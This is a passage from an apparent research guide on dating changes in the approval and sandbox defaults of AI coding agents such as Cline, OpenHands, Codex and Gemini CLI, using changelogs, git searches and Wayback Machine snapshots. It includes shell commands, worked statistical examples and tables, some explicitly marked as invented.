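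Sometimes developers want an update to change saved settings, so they write migration code, which runs after the update and converts old values to new ones. Cline 4.1.25 has an example, although it concerns network addresses rather than permissions. Earlier versions silently added `/v1` to some model addresses. The new version uses each address as the user typed it, but adds `/v1` once to affected addresses that older versions had saved, so that existing setups keep working. As a result, two users who typed the same address, one before the update and one after, now have different values on disk.

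Migration code can do the same to permissions. It erases the old value, so examining the machine later won't show what the user originally chose. Migration can also introduce errors, such as one fixed in Cline 4.1.24 that added an empty model provider to settings migrated from older versions. The changelog for 3.13.2 lists a fix for "auto approve settings becoming unset", so before that version some people apparently lost their saved permissions even though the built-in values hadn't changed.

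Developers may also give new users a different default on purpose. In 3.6.5 Cline added a setting for using separate models when planning and acting, with a note that it starts disabled for new users. This search finds many such rules, because developers tend to explain them in comments:

```
git grep -n -i -E 'migrat|(new|existing) user' v3.68.0 -- src
```

Release notes sometimes state whether a new default affects users' saved selections. The notes for 4.1.27 announce the new default model and add that saved selections are "untouched". Most entries about defaults don't include such a statement, and without one a researcher shouldn't assume that saved selections stayed the same.

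### Two engines in one version of the extension

By August 2026, people with the same version of the Cline extension and the same saved settings could have different permissions. Some editor windows ran a newer engine that Cline calls the SDK bundle, and the changes in several releases applied only to those windows, according to the release notes.

One of these changes widened an existing permission. Before 4.1.15, the setting "Use MCP servers" applied only to tools the user had also approved individually. Since that version, which Releasebot first recorded on 24 August, the same saved value has covered every MCP tool. If a user had turned the setting on and then approved two tools out of ten, Cline could now use all ten without asking. Two days later, in 4.1.16, Cline hid the checkboxes for individual tools because they no longer had any effect.

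Several of Releasebot's summaries of these releases are misleading. Cline's notes refer to "windows running that bundle", meaning editor windows, but the summaries describe fixes for Microsoft Windows. A researcher who read only the summaries would record a change as specific to one operating system when it applied to all of them.

Other changes since January 2026 affected what Cline may do by default:

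- **30 January, 3.56.0.** Cline turned off strict plan mode, a restriction on what the agent does while planning, according to changelogs-info's *Cline*.
- **Mid-September, 4.1.19.** Cline turned on web search for models that support it, except in YOLO mode. If the program can't read the settings file, web search stays off.
- **About 22 September, 4.1.20.** Sub-agents that users had configured themselves stopped asking about each action once the user had approved handing over the task.

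The September dates are when Releasebot first detected the notes, so the releases may be slightly older. Since version 4.1.25, Cline has also been gradually introducing cloud sessions, which run in a hosted sandbox. Their screen has had no auto-approve controls since 4.1.26, so a history of the extension's settings doesn't cover them.

### Cline's command-line program and SDK

Cline announced version 2.0 of its command-line program on 5 February 2026. Cline's older documentation describes an interactive mode, where the user approves or modifies actions, and a `--yolo` flag for unattended work. The package description copied by PkgStats also lists `--yolo` separately from ordinary commands such as `cline "your prompt"` and describes the flag as skipping approval prompts.

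The current rule is the opposite. According to Cline's *CLI Reference*, a command that includes a prompt runs in YOLO mode unless the user adds `--auto-approve false` or chooses another mode. Automatic approval is also the program's general default, but the same version asks for approval by default when an editor runs it through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a standard way of connecting editors to agents.

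The reference includes sample output from 7 October 2026, so the current page is at least that recent. The older descriptions have no dates. This leaves a wide dating interval, from February to late 2026, which the published packages can narrow. The help text now includes the rule about YOLO mode, so it's enough to print it for a few versions:

```
npm view cline time --json
docker run --rm node:22 npx -y cline@VERSION --help | grep -i -E 'yolo|auto-approve'
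```

The change matters most in automated pipelines, where nobody is watching. Cline's guide to reviewing pull requests on GitHub explains that the agent can start work immediately because prompt runs begin in YOLO mode. Cline also has no list of permitted or forbidden shell commands, so users who want to block one have to write a hook, a script that checks each action before it runs.

Until a fix in February 2026, running Cline's command-line program in YOLO mode saved that choice to disk. Someone who tried the mode once could apparently have had it in later sessions without choosing it again. A researcher examining a machine from that period shouldn't treat a saved YOLO setting as proof that its owner wanted it permanently. For tests, the option `--data-dir` starts Cline with separate saved data.

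The fix appears in the notes for 3.67.0, from 24 February, but that is a version of the extension. The command-line program had its own numbers, such as `v2.4.2-cli`, in the same repository. The search for the first release with a fix therefore has to include only the tags for the right product:

```
git tag --contains COMMIT --list '*-cli' --sort=creatordate | head -1
```

Without `--list`, git might return an extension release that command-line users never installed.

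The SDK has its own default. According to Cline's *Permission Handling*, if a developer sets no policy for a tool, the agent can use it without approval. People who use the finished program may never see this choice. Their default is whatever the developer set, or Cline's built-in value where the developer set nothing.

### OpenHands: from a web interface to an SDK

OpenHands has two generations of code, which its developers call V0 and V1. In V0, a setting called confirmation mode made the agent wait for the user's approval. It was off unless someone turned it on. OpenHands' *Security*, a README from the V0 code, gives the line to add to the file `config.toml`:

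```
[security]
confirmation_mode = true
```

In the web interface, users turned on the security feature by choosing an analyzer, a component that rates how risky each action is. Headless runs took this setting from the configuration file. The README labels one analyzer "Default", meaning that it was the standard choice of analyzer. The label doesn't mean that the agent asked for confirmation by default.

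V0 limited the agent mainly by running its commands in a sandbox, a Docker container separate from the user's files except those the user shared with it. With default settings, the agent could act without asking, but mostly inside the container.

The V1 SDK made that isolation optional. A developer starts a session by creating a conversation and giving it a workspace. According to OpenHands, the agent runs locally if the workspace is local and connects to a server if it is remote. Agenter, a separate project that can run several agents, lists its OpenHands SDK option as having no sandbox and full access.

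Approval in the SDK depends on a confirmation policy. OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* describes three:

- `AlwaysConfirm` asks before every action.
- `NeverConfirm` never asks.
- `ConfirmRisky` asks when an analyzer rates an action as risky enough.

OpenHands' description of its security system labels `ConfirmRisky` the "Default Policy", with high risk as the threshold. But *On Conversation Update*, an OpenHands page describing the data that the system exchanges, gives `NeverConfirm` as the default for a conversation. The second page is better evidence because it has the form of a schema, which tools normally generate from the program's own data definitions. The SDK's instructions are also consistent with `NeverConfirm`, since they tell developers to set a policy themselves and warn that adding an analyzer doesn't change when the agent asks for confirmation.

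The code can settle the question without an account or a model:

```
pip install openhands-sdk
python - <<'EOF'
from openhands.sdk.conversation.state import ConversationState
field = ConversationState.model_fields["confirmation_policy"]
print(repr(field.get_default(call_default_factory=True)))
EOF
```

If the schema matches the code, this prints a `NeverConfirm` object. Installing older versions with `openhands-sdk==VERSION` would show whether the value has changed. The label may refer to the initial settings of `ConfirmRisky`, or to a choice made in one of the products.

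Mistaking the label for the built-in value greatly changes the result. Under `ConfirmRisky`, the agent asks for approval of high-risk actions and, unless the developer changes this, actions of unknown risk. Under `NeverConfirm`, it never asks. A local conversation with no other settings would therefore run without approval prompts or a container. V0 and the SDK both start without asking, so a history that recorded only confirmation would show no change between them and would miss the loss of the sandbox.

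The command-line program uses the SDK, according to OpenHands, but it can replace the policy when it starts a conversation. To find its effective default, search its own code:

```
git grep -n -E 'set_confirmation_policy\(|NeverConfirm|AlwaysConfirm|ConfirmRisky'
```

If the search finds no call that runs at startup, the SDK's value applies; otherwise, the program's choice overrides it. Headless runs need a separate check because no user is there to answer approval requests. When a policy requires approval, the conversation stops with the status `waiting_for_confirmation` until the calling program approves or rejects the action. A headless program therefore has to use `NeverConfirm` or contain code that answers for the user. Searching its code for `waiting_for_confirmation` shows which method the developers chose.

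### Joining renamed and split repositories

Cline was called Claude Dev until version 2.0.0, which Cline's *Releases* (2024) dates to 9 October. OpenHands was originally OpenDevin, and its repository later moved from the GitHub organisation All-Hands-AI to one called OpenHands.

GitHub normally redirects an old repository address to the new one, so old links still work. Records made by others keep the old name, however. A search of GH Archive for `cline/cline` will miss events from the time when the repository was `saoudrizwan/claude-dev`. The repository's numerical identifier stays the same when its name changes, and this command prints it with the current name:

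```
gh api repos/All-Hands-AI/OpenHands --jq '.id, .full_name'
```

The name changed inside the OpenHands code too, where the main folder went from `opendevin` to `openhands`. A search limited to the new folder stops at the renaming. It's safer to search the whole repository for the setting:

```
git log --reverse --oneline -G'confirmation_mode' -- '*.py' '*.toml'
```

A split is harder to follow than a renaming. The OpenHands SDK is in its own repository, `software-agent-sdk`, and git has no record connecting its first commit to the older code. The developers also redesigned the agent instead of copying it, so comparing files won't find many matches. Comments in the new code help, because some name the part they replace. OpenHands describes the SDK's analyzer as similar to the older `LLMRiskAnalyzer`, for example. The names correspond roughly as follows:

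| V0 | SDK |
|---|---|
| `confirmation_mode`, either on or off | `confirmation_policy`, with three choices |
| `LLMRiskAnalyzer` | `LLMSecurityAnalyzer` |
| `ActionSecurityRisk` | `SecurityRisk` |

The next step is to find out when each product adopted the new code. A Python project normally lists the packages it needs in a file called `pyproject.toml`. In the repository of the web interface or the command-line program, this search finds the commits that added the SDK or changed the required version:

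```
git log --reverse --date=short --format='%cd %h %s' -G'openhands-sdk' -- pyproject.toml
```

A change to a default in the SDK reaches command-line users only after the command-line program accepts the new SDK version and they install it. If the program's dependency file allows a range of SDK versions, the project's lock file, which records exact versions, may show which one its developers used. Unless installation follows the lock file, two people who installed the same command-line version a month apart could have different SDK versions.

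The products may have adopted the SDK at different times, and V0 could remain in use alongside it, so no single date for OpenHands' switch to V1 applies to everyone. The combined documentation that OpenHands publishes for language models covers only V1 and deliberately leaves out the V0 pages. For the older defaults, researchers need the old code, the README files stored with it, or archived pages.

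In the table below, a date with "documented" is when a source describes the default, not when the default began.

| Agent | Product | User group | Default | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Extension | New users | Values in the constant for the version they install | Some changed in 3.15.2, between May and August 2025 |
| Cline | Extension | People with saved settings | Their saved values, unless an update rewrites them | No fixed end |
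| Cline | Command line, with a prompt | People who set no approval option | YOLO mode | Began between February and late 2026 |
| Cline | Command line, run by an editor through ACP | People who set no approval option | Asks | Documented in late 2026 |
| Cline | SDK | Developers who set no tool policy | Runs tools without asking | Documented in 2026 |
| OpenHands | V0 web interface and headless runs | People who hadn't turned on confirmation | Doesn't ask; Docker container | Until each product left V0 |
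| OpenHands | V1 SDK, local workspace | Developers who set no policy | `NeverConfirm`; no container | Documented in 2026 |
| OpenHands | V1 command line | People who set no policy | The program's own policy, or the SDK's if it sets none | Depends on the program and SDK versions |

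## Dating a change from archived web pages

Some of the defaults above are dated only as "documented in 2026" because the pages that describe them are undated. A web archive can supply dates. If a March snapshot says an agent asks before running commands and an April snapshot says it doesn't, the page changed between the two. This also works for closed-source agents. However, it dates the change in the documentation, which can come before or after the change in the program.

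### How the archive records a page

The Wayback Machine uses crawlers, programs that automatically request web pages much as a browser would, and stores each server's response with the time in UTC. That time comes from the archive's own clock, so a developer can't change it. People can also ask the archive to save a page immediately. Most pages have no fixed schedule, so one page may have ten snapshots in a week and then none for two months.

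The archive adds a line to its CDX index for each response. Archive-It, the Internet Archive's subscription service, uses the same kind of index and explains its fields. The most useful fields here are the time, the server's status code and the digest. A status code of 200 means success, 301 means the page has moved, 404 means the server found no page, and 500 or above means a server error. The digest is a short string computed from the content with the SHA-1 algorithm. Identical content gives the same digest, and changing even one character gives a different one.

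These commands print the index lines for one address:

```
wb() { curl -sfG --compressed --retry 3 --retry-delay 5 --proto-default https "$@"; sleep 5; }
cdx=web.archive.org/cdx/search/cdx
wb $cdx -d url=ADDRESS -d fl=timestamp,statuscode,digest
```

The index is more complete than the calendar on the archive's website. Archive-It's calendar, for example, groups snapshots taken close together under a single time.

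Most snapshots of a page are repeats. In one case described in Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs*, 879 snapshots of a US government page on vaccine safety contained only four versions. Adding `-d collapse=digest` to the query hides each line whose digest matches that of the line before it. *Comparing CDX APIs*, a notebook on how different archives answer such queries, notes that repeats that aren't adjacent remain. This helps when tracing a default, because if developers changed a page and later restored the old text, all three stages stay in the list.

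The collapsed list is good for counting versions, but dating a change requires the full list. Preserve Public Health Data's *Downloading from the Internet Archive* explains that the collapsed query returns only the first snapshot in each group. The last snapshot with the old text is therefore missing, and the interval in which the change could have happened looks wider than it is.

A new digest doesn't always mean new text either, since it may reflect a different footer or an error message in place of the page. Security Force Monitor's *Not all snapshots are created equal* (2018) examines a page from Mexico's defence ministry with 57 snapshots. Collapsing by digest left 31, of which only 12 had useful content. The rest were server errors, recorded after the ministry changed its website.

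### From snapshots to a dating interval

Dating a change starts with listing every address the page has had. Claude Code's documentation was first on `docs.anthropic.com`, where Anthropic described the program as a research preview, then moved to `docs.claude.com` and later to `code.claude.com`. Content also moved between pages. In May 2025, the table of actions that need approval was on *Manage permissions and security*. The table is now on *Configure permissions*, and the security page had become *How we approach security* by the time the documentation was on `docs.claude.com`. A researcher who followed only the security page could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had deleted the table.

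A line with status 301 shows that a page had moved by that date, and opening the snapshot usually leads to the new address. When there was no redirect, a search by prefix lists every archived address in a folder:

```
wb $cdx -d url=docs.anthropic.com/en/docs/claude-code/ \
   -d matchType=prefix -d collapse=urlkey -d fl=original
```

The next step is to choose a phrase that appears only in the old text and one that appears only in the new. For Codex, one of the two could be "workspace write + on-request approvals", from the section "Defaults and recommendations" in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Short phrases without links, code formatting or apostrophes work best, because HTML can split or alter other phrases.

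With the addresses in `addresses.txt`, one per line, the following script downloads one copy of each distinct version and labels every usable snapshot:

```
OLD='phrase from the old text'
NEW='phrase from the new text'

while read -r page; do
  wb $cdx -d "url=$page" -d fl=timestamp,statuscode,digest,original
done < addresses.txt | sort > list.txt

awk '$2 == 200 && !seen[$3]++ { print $1, $3, $4 }' list.txt |
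while read -r time digest page; do
  wb "web.archive.org/web/${time}id_/$page" > "$digest.html"
done

while read -r time status digest page; do
  case $status in 200|-) ;; *) continue ;; esac
  if   grep -qsF "$OLD" "$digest.html"; then echo "$time old $page"
  elif grep -qsF "$NEW" "$digest.html"; then echo "$time new $page"
  else echo "$time unclear $page"; fi
done < list.txt
```

Adding `id_` after the timestamp requests the stored file without the archive's toolbar and rewritten links. The source code of wayback, a Python library for the archive, uses the same form. The script also keeps lines with a dash instead of a status code. A dash usually means that the crawler found unchanged content and the archive recorded the visit without storing a second copy. Archive-It avoids storing duplicates in the same way. Keeping only lines with status 200 would discard some of the best evidence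 that the old text was still there.

The dating interval runs from the last "old" line to the first "new" one. An "unclear" line can't narrow it, because developers often reword a sentence without changing the default. If "old" lines appear after "new" ones, the developers may have reversed the change, or the old address may still have been serving an outdated copy after the page moved. Looking at each address separately can help distinguish the two.

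The snapshots in this table are invented:

| Date | Status | Digest | Default described on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 200 | A | Asks before running commands |
| 9 March | 200 | B | Asks (only the footer is new) |
| 30 March | 200 | B | Asks |
| 8 April | 503 | C | None: server error |
| 19 April | 200 | D | Runs commands without asking |
| 27 April | 200 | D | Runs commands without asking |

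The page changed between 30 March and 19 April, an interval of 20 days. A list collapsed by digest would omit the 30 March line, and the interval would seem to be 41 days. If the server had worked on 8 April, that day's snapshot would have narrowed the interval to 9 or 11 days.

### How precise the date is

If nothing else is known, the change is equally likely to have happened at any moment in the interval, and the midpoint is the best single estimate. For an interval of width *w*, the average squared distance from the midpoint is *w*²/12, so the standard error is *w*/√12, or about 0.29*w*. In the invented example, the estimate is 9 April, with a standard error of 5.8 days, and it is at most 10 days off.

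The usual doubling of the standard error to get a 95 per cent range doesn't work here, because adding 11.5 days on either side gives a range wider than the interval itself. For a single change, it's better to report the two end dates. The standard error is more useful in calculations, such as how long a default lasted. If the default's start lies in an interval of width *w*₁ and its end in a separate interval of width *w*₂, the standard error of its duration is √((*w*₁² + *w*₂²)/12), provided the two errors are independent.

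Assuming that a change is equally likely at any moment between two captures is a simplification, because developers tend to update documentation on working days and around releases. If a release falls between the captures, its date may be a better guess than the midpoint.

An archive can also miss a default altogether. Suppose the crawler visits every *g* days and a default lasts *d* days, with *d* smaller than *g*. The crawler misses it if it begins within the first *g* − *d* days after a visit, because it is gone before the next one. The probability of a miss is therefore 1 − *d*/*g*. If the visits come at random, at an average rate of λ per day, the probability of no visit in *d* days is e^(−λ*d*). The table compares the two for visits every 20 days, again with invented numbers:

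| Default lasted | Missed with regular visits | Missed with random visits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 75% | 78% |
| 10 days | 50% | 61% |
| 20 days | 0% | 37% |
| 40 days | 0% | 14% |

If an archive captures a page at random times, a default has to last about three times the average gap between captures for the chance of missing it to fall to 5 per cent.

Archive visits often come in bursts, which makes the average gap between snapshots misleading. For example, a hypothetical page might have five snapshots over 60 days, separated by gaps of 2, 2, 2 and 54 days. The average gap is 15 days, so the formula for regular visits gives a 33 per cent chance of missing a default that lasted 10 days. The actual chance is 44/60, or 73 per cent, because the default is missed if it begins in the first 44 days of the long gap. A change to this page is also far more likely to fall in the long gap than in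 a short one, so the interval around it would be 49 days wide on average, not 15.

So the number to report is the longest gap between usable snapshots, along with how many there are. This command prints both from the list made earlier:

```
awk '$2 == 200 || $2 == "-" { print $1 }' list.txt | sort -u | python3 -c '
import sys
from datetime import datetime as D
t = [D.strptime(x.strip(), "%Y%m%d%H%M%S") for x in sys.stdin]
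gap, a, b = max((b - a, a, b) for a, b in zip(t, t[1:]))
print(len(t), "snapshots; longest gap", gap, "after", a)'
```

If the documentation moved, delete the lines for addresses that no longer held the relevant text before running it.

### What studies of privacy policies show

Privacy researchers have used archived pages this way on a much larger scale. The closest precedent for agent documentation is *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 11 companies that make language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, up to August 2025. It draws on 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents, and reports 3,463 sentence-level edits between successive versions.

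They also had to handle moved pages. OpenAI had moved its privacy policy to another folder of its website, and they found the old location in the Wayback Machine's site map, a diagram of the archived pages on a domain. They then downloaded the snapshots with Waybackpack, retried each failed download up to three times, and discarded the files that still weren't valid. Before looking for duplicates, they removed footers and similar material, which solves the problem of digests that change when the text doesn't. They kept only the first snapshot of each version, which was enough to study how policies evolve, but dating a change to a narrow interval would also have required the last snapshot of each version.

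To find the edits, a program split each version into sentences and ignored the ones that hadn't changed. It paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.5, it counted the pair as a modification. Otherwise, it counted the old sentence as deleted. It counted unmatched new sentences as additions. Two of the researchers then sorted the edits into categories by hand, agreeing on 92.8 per cent.

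The same program would work on agent documentation, although a changed default can be a very small edit. For example, the invented sentences "By default, the agent asks before running a command." and "By default, the agent runs commands without asking." score about 0.66. The program would class that change as a modification, along with any minor rewording, so someone still has to read the modifications.

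Researchers who sample the archive infrequently can miss versions of a policy. In *Privacy Policies over Time*, Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021) collected 1,071,488 English-language policies from more than 130,000 websites, some from the 1990s. To keep the work manageable, they took one snapshot from each half of the year. Tao and colleagues found 13 versions of Anthropic's policy, with effective dates from February 2023 to May 2025. Half-yearly sampling could have found at most five of them.

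Infrequent snapshots could also miss or misdate changes in agent defaults. Codex's rules of 7 August 2025 lasted 99 days, until OpenAI fixed the trust question on 14 November. Even if the documentation had always matched the program, snapshots six months apart would have had about a 46 per cent chance of missing those rules. Dating a change from such snapshots gives a standard error of more than seven weeks, compared with about nine days for monthly snapshots.

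Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, sampled monthly where the archive allowed it. She fetched 1,068,683 documents, of which 120,265 were distinct. On average, each link had 39.1 snapshots but only 4.4 distinct texts. After she removed texts that weren't in English, those under 100 words (mostly error messages and summaries) and those that weren't privacy policies, 56,416 remained, about 5 per cent of what she had downloaded. Most of the documents she dropped were repeats, which are still useful for dating.

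To find privacy policies that had moved, Wagner revisited each site's home page at regular intervals and collected its current privacy link. Researchers can do the same for an agent by following the links on archived copies of its documentation's front page. Privacy policies are easier to date than agent documentation because they often include the date they took effect, which researchers can compare with the snapshots. For an undated permissions page, the snapshots may be the only evidence of when it changed.

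### Gaps in the archive

Many sites send the browser a nearly empty page and a script that fetches the text separately. The archived page then lacks the text, which is in another file that the archive may not have. Preserve Public Health Data warns that a query for the page's folder won't return files stored elsewhere on the site or on a different domain. A researcher has to find those files' addresses in the page's code and look up each one.

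When someone opens a snapshot in a browser, the archive fills in images, scripts and data from whatever copies it has, which may come from other dates. A page captured on 1 June could therefore display text captured on 10 July. Amos and colleagues guarded against related errors by abandoning any visit that the archive redirected to the live site or to a different half-year, and by blocking all requests to live websites. Dating a single phrase is simpler. If the phrase is in the file downloaded with `id_`, it has that snapshot's date. If it appears only in the browser, it came from another file and has that file's date.

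**Periods with few snapshots.** The Wayback Machine's coverage of some sites fell sharply in 2025. Gizmodo's *The Wayback Machine’s Snapshotting Operations Are Undergoing a ‘Breakdown’* (2025) gives figures from the journalism publication Nieman Lab. The archive showed 1.2 million snapshots of 100 news sites' home pages between 1 January and 15 May, but only 148,628 between 17 May and 1 October. That is a fall of 87 per cent, from about 89 snapshots per site per day to about 11.

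Codex's approval default changed during those months, on 7 August. The news figures don't show how well the archive covered developers' documentation, however.

Some of the missing snapshots may exist but not yet be indexed. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, gave this as the main cause in a message printed in beSpacific's *Way Back Machine and delayed indexing of pages* (2025). He wrote that the indexes had fallen behind the archiving and that some entries were dropping out as they moved from one level of index to another. In November 2025 he hoped to have mostly caught up by the end of the year. A gap found in 2025 is therefore worth checking again, and a list of snapshots should include the date of the query.

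**Blocked sites.** A site's owner can use a `robots.txt` file to ask crawlers to stay away, or get the archive to exclude the site. More and more news publishers do so because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive. In April 2026, *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* (Lozo) put the number of sites blocking the archive at 241. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reported a Nieman Lab count of more than 340 local news sites in the US alone, and heise online's *Fighting AI training* found that European media were blocking it too. In Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director Pushes Back on AI Scraping Fears Driving Archive Blocks*, Graham called the publishers' concerns "unfounded".

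These counts cover news sites, so they are not evidence that agent developers block the archive. The blocks matter more for supporting evidence, such as news reports of a changed default. Reddit, where users discuss how their agents behave, has also blocked the archive.

A page the archive has excluded can look much like one it has no copy of. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that, for some newspapers, the Wayback Machine displays a message that the address "has been excluded". But a script querying the index may get only an empty list or an error. According to a comment in the wayback library's code, the standard index address obeys `robots.txt`, while a newer one ignores it. Researchers should therefore check an empty result from the standard address against the newer one and in a browser. They should also keep their own copies of the snapshots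 they rely on, because an owner can request exclusion after the archive has saved a page.

**Download limits.** The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reports that the archive limits bulk downloads. Preserve Public Health Data found that asking it to save more than 15 pages a minute led to a five-minute block. The five-second pause in the script above should be enough for a single page's history, but collecting the documentation of thirty agents will probably take days.

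### Other archives and plain-text copies

Other archives may have visited on the days the Wayback Machine missed. Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the web, publishes an index for each crawl. With a tool described in Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index*, this command searches the crawl of October 2025:

```
cdxt --crawl CC-MAIN-2025-43 iter 'ADDRESS'
```

The Portuguese web archive also accepts the kind of query used above, according to Arquivo.pt's *URL search*. Some archives don't support `collapse`, so repeated results may have to be removed afterwards. In the invented example, a copy from 5 April with the old text would shorten the interval from 20 days to 14.

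Plain-text versions of documentation avoid several of the archive's problems. Developers now publish them so that language models can read them easily. OpenAI's *Codex*, the index of the agent's documentation, notes that every page has a version in Markdown, a simple text format, at an address ending in `.md`. It also links to `llms-full.txt`, a single file that contains all the guides and references and begins with the page on approvals. Anthropic also publishes Markdown pages and lists their addresses in `llms.txt`.

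A Markdown page needs no scripts, so the sentence is in the stored file itself. It also has no menus or footers to change the digest. A single snapshot of the combined file contains every page, including any that the archive never saved separately or that later moved. But its digest changes whenever OpenAI edits any page, so detecting a change means comparing the relevant section instead. These files have their own addresses and may have far fewer snapshots than the ordinary pages, so both versions belong in `addresses.txt`.

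Some people copy the plain-text pages into a git repository at short intervals. oikon48, in *Claude Code Documentation Tracker*, describes a program that downloads Claude Code's documentation four times a day and commits any changes. Another copy, described in nikiforovall.blog's *Use Claude Code Docs*, updates every three hours. The search commands for source code work on these repositories too:

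```
git log --format='%cI %h %s' -G'PHRASE' -- docs/en
```

With a check every six hours, the standard error of a date is under two hours, much better than most archived pages allow. The tracker commits only when something has changed, so the last evidence of the old text is the previous successful check, not the previous commit. If several checks in a row failed, the interval is wider than six hours, and oikon48's repository has a folder that records failures, which helps to detect this. The tracker also deletes its copy of a page that disappears from Anthropic's list, so a deletion may just mean that the page has moved. Like any git history, the tracker's history gives only a latest possible date for text that was already present when tracking began.

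When developers keep the documentation in the same repository as the code, no archive is necessary. Google does this for Gemini CLI, and `git log -G'PHRASE' -- docs` finds the commit that changed a sentence. The commit date is the date of the edit to the source file, but the public website may have displayed the old text for a while longer.

Private copies can fill remaining gaps. Someone saved Anthropic's *Manage permissions and security* to a collection of notes dated 25 May 2025. At that time Claude Code could read files without approval but needed it for shell commands and edits. Tech Dev Notes (2026) has the text of a permissions page for Cursor, an AI code editor, as of 26 June 2026. According to that page, the agent asks by default before fetching any web page the user hasn't already allowed. The dates on such copies come from the person or program that made them, so they are weaker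 evidence than an archive's dates. If the notes are in a public git repository, its push events on GitHub may provide an independent date by which the copy existed.

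## Where documentation and program disagree

An archive can date a sentence in the documentation to within hours, but that date may be wrong for the default the sentence describes. Developers may update a page days or months after they change the program, or publish new text before most users have the new version. Some sentences also describe what a developer recommends rather than what the program does by default.

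What an archived snapshot shows depends on whether the developer updated the documentation before or after the program. If a developer always updates the documentation late, a snapshot with the new text shows that the program had already changed, but one with the old text doesn't show that the old default was still in force. If the developer always updates it early, the old text shows that the program hadn't changed yet, but the new text doesn't show that it had. Researchers rarely know in advance which was updated first, so they have to date the change from the program itself.

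### Codex: five days behind

OpenAI removed the `untrusted` policy in Codex 0.149.0 on 20 August 2026, but its approvals page still described the policy on 25 August. Crosley lists the outdated passages in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*. They also appear in a copy of the page from 7 June, when they were correct.

Someone using snapshots to date the removal would have taken the 25 August snapshot as evidence that the old policy still applied. Their estimated date range would then have started five days after the real change, and so excluded it. More frequent snapshots would have narrowed the range, but still around the wrong date.

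Crosley found the gap by running version 0.149.1 with an empty settings folder. The old value stopped the session whether he put it in the main settings file, a profile file or a command-line override. The program also rejected the flag `-a untrusted` with an error.

That test covers 0.149.1, and the changelog attributes the removal to 0.149.0. Running the neighbouring versions would confirm it:

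```
for v in 0.148.0 0.149.0 0.149.1; do
  echo "== $v"
  CODEX_HOME=$(mktemp -d) npx -y "@openai/codex@$v" -a untrusted --version
done
```

If the changelog is right, the first version prints its number and the other two print the error.

OpenAI's configuration reference was also partly out of date. Its entry for `approval_policy` correctly described `on-failure` as deprecated, but the entry's list of accepted values still began with `untrusted`. One current detail therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the entry or page is current.

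### Gemini CLI: two official answers on one day

A copy of Google's *Trusted Folders* from 14 August 2026 describes folder trust as "disabled by default" and explains how to turn it on. Google's configuration reference, copied the same day, lists the default of `security.folderTrust.enabled` as `true`.

When folder trust is on, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings and `.env` files in an untrusted folder, doesn't connect to MCP servers and asks before running any tool. None of these restrictions apply when folder trust is off, even if the user opens an unfamiliar project.

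A script generates the reference's list of settings from the code, so the reference is better evidence than the sentence in *Trusted Folders*, which is not generated this way. In the Markdown source, the list sits between two comments that contain the word `AUTOGEN`. According to a Chinese-language guide on GitCode, the script is `generate-settings-doc.ts`, and it reads `settingsSchema.ts`, which defines the settings and their built-in values.

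| Date of the copy | Document | Folder trust |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Mirror of *Trusted Folders* | Off |
| By May 2026 | Generated table in a fork's copy of Google's documentation | On |
| By May 2026 | *Trusted Folders* in the same package | Off |
| 6 July 2026 | Generated table on Google's settings page | On |
| 14 August 2026 | Generated table in Google's configuration reference | On |
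| 14 August 2026 | *Trusted Folders* | Off |
| 20 August 2026 | *Trusted Folders* | Off |

The hand-written page was wrong by 6 July at the latest and stayed wrong for at least six more weeks. The error is probably older, because the fork's package contains both statements. But the fork's developers could have changed the built-in value and generated a new table, so its `true` is weaker evidence about Google's program.

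The age of the fork's copy is also uncertain. Its release page lists 0.28.0, from February 2026, as the latest stable version, but Google's release pages can be out of date. A March 2026 copy of the changelog lists 0.23.0 as the latest version, although 0.34.0 was already out. The fork's settings table has plan mode switched on, which Google announced only with 0.34.0. Either the copy is newer than its release page suggests or the fork changed the value. This makes the February limit for the arrival of `general.defaultApprovalMode` less certain, because that limit is based on the same package.

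Google's release notes for 0.24.0, from 14 January 2026, seem to give the date of the switch, since they announce that default folder trust is "now set to untrusted". However, that wording may refer to a different default. Inventive HQ's *Fix "Cannot enable privileged approval modes in an untrusted folder"* sets out how Gemini CLI decides whether to trust a folder:

1. If the code editor reports whether it trusts the folder, Gemini CLI uses that answer.
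2. Otherwise, if the folder-trust feature is on, it uses the saved decision, and treats a folder without one as untrusted.
3. If the feature is off, it trusts every folder.

The January change (#15943) may have altered only what happens in step 2 to a folder without a saved decision. If the feature was still off by default, people who had set nothing would have noticed no difference in January, and new folders would have started with restrictions only after Google switched the feature on. The code can separate the two events. This loop prints the built-in value of the on/off setting in each main release:

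```
for t in $(git tag --sort=v:refname | grep -E '^v0\.[0-9]+\.0$'); do
  echo "$t $(git show "$t:packages/cli/src/config/settingsSchema.ts" 2>/dev/null |
    grep -A 20 'folderTrust: {' | grep -m 1 -E 'default: (true|false)')"
done
git log -p --grep='(#15943)$' origin/main -- packages
```

The feature first came on by default in the first release marked `true`, unless an earlier patch release already had the change. The last command shows what #15943 changed.

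The generated value isn't always the effective default. Headless runs before 0.39.1 trusted the current folder automatically, as Miggo's copy of Google's advisory confirms. "Disabled" described those runs more accurately than `true`, although the sentence that used it was wrong about the setting.

*Trusted Folders* also shows why the date at the foot of a page is a poor guide to the age of its individual sentences. The August copy covers the `--skip-trust` flag and the error that stops a headless run in an untrusted folder, both part of the newer headless rules. Someone at Google added these but left the old sentence in place a few paragraphs above. Because Google keeps its documentation in git, `git blame` can date that sentence separately from the surrounding text.

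### When only the documentation changes

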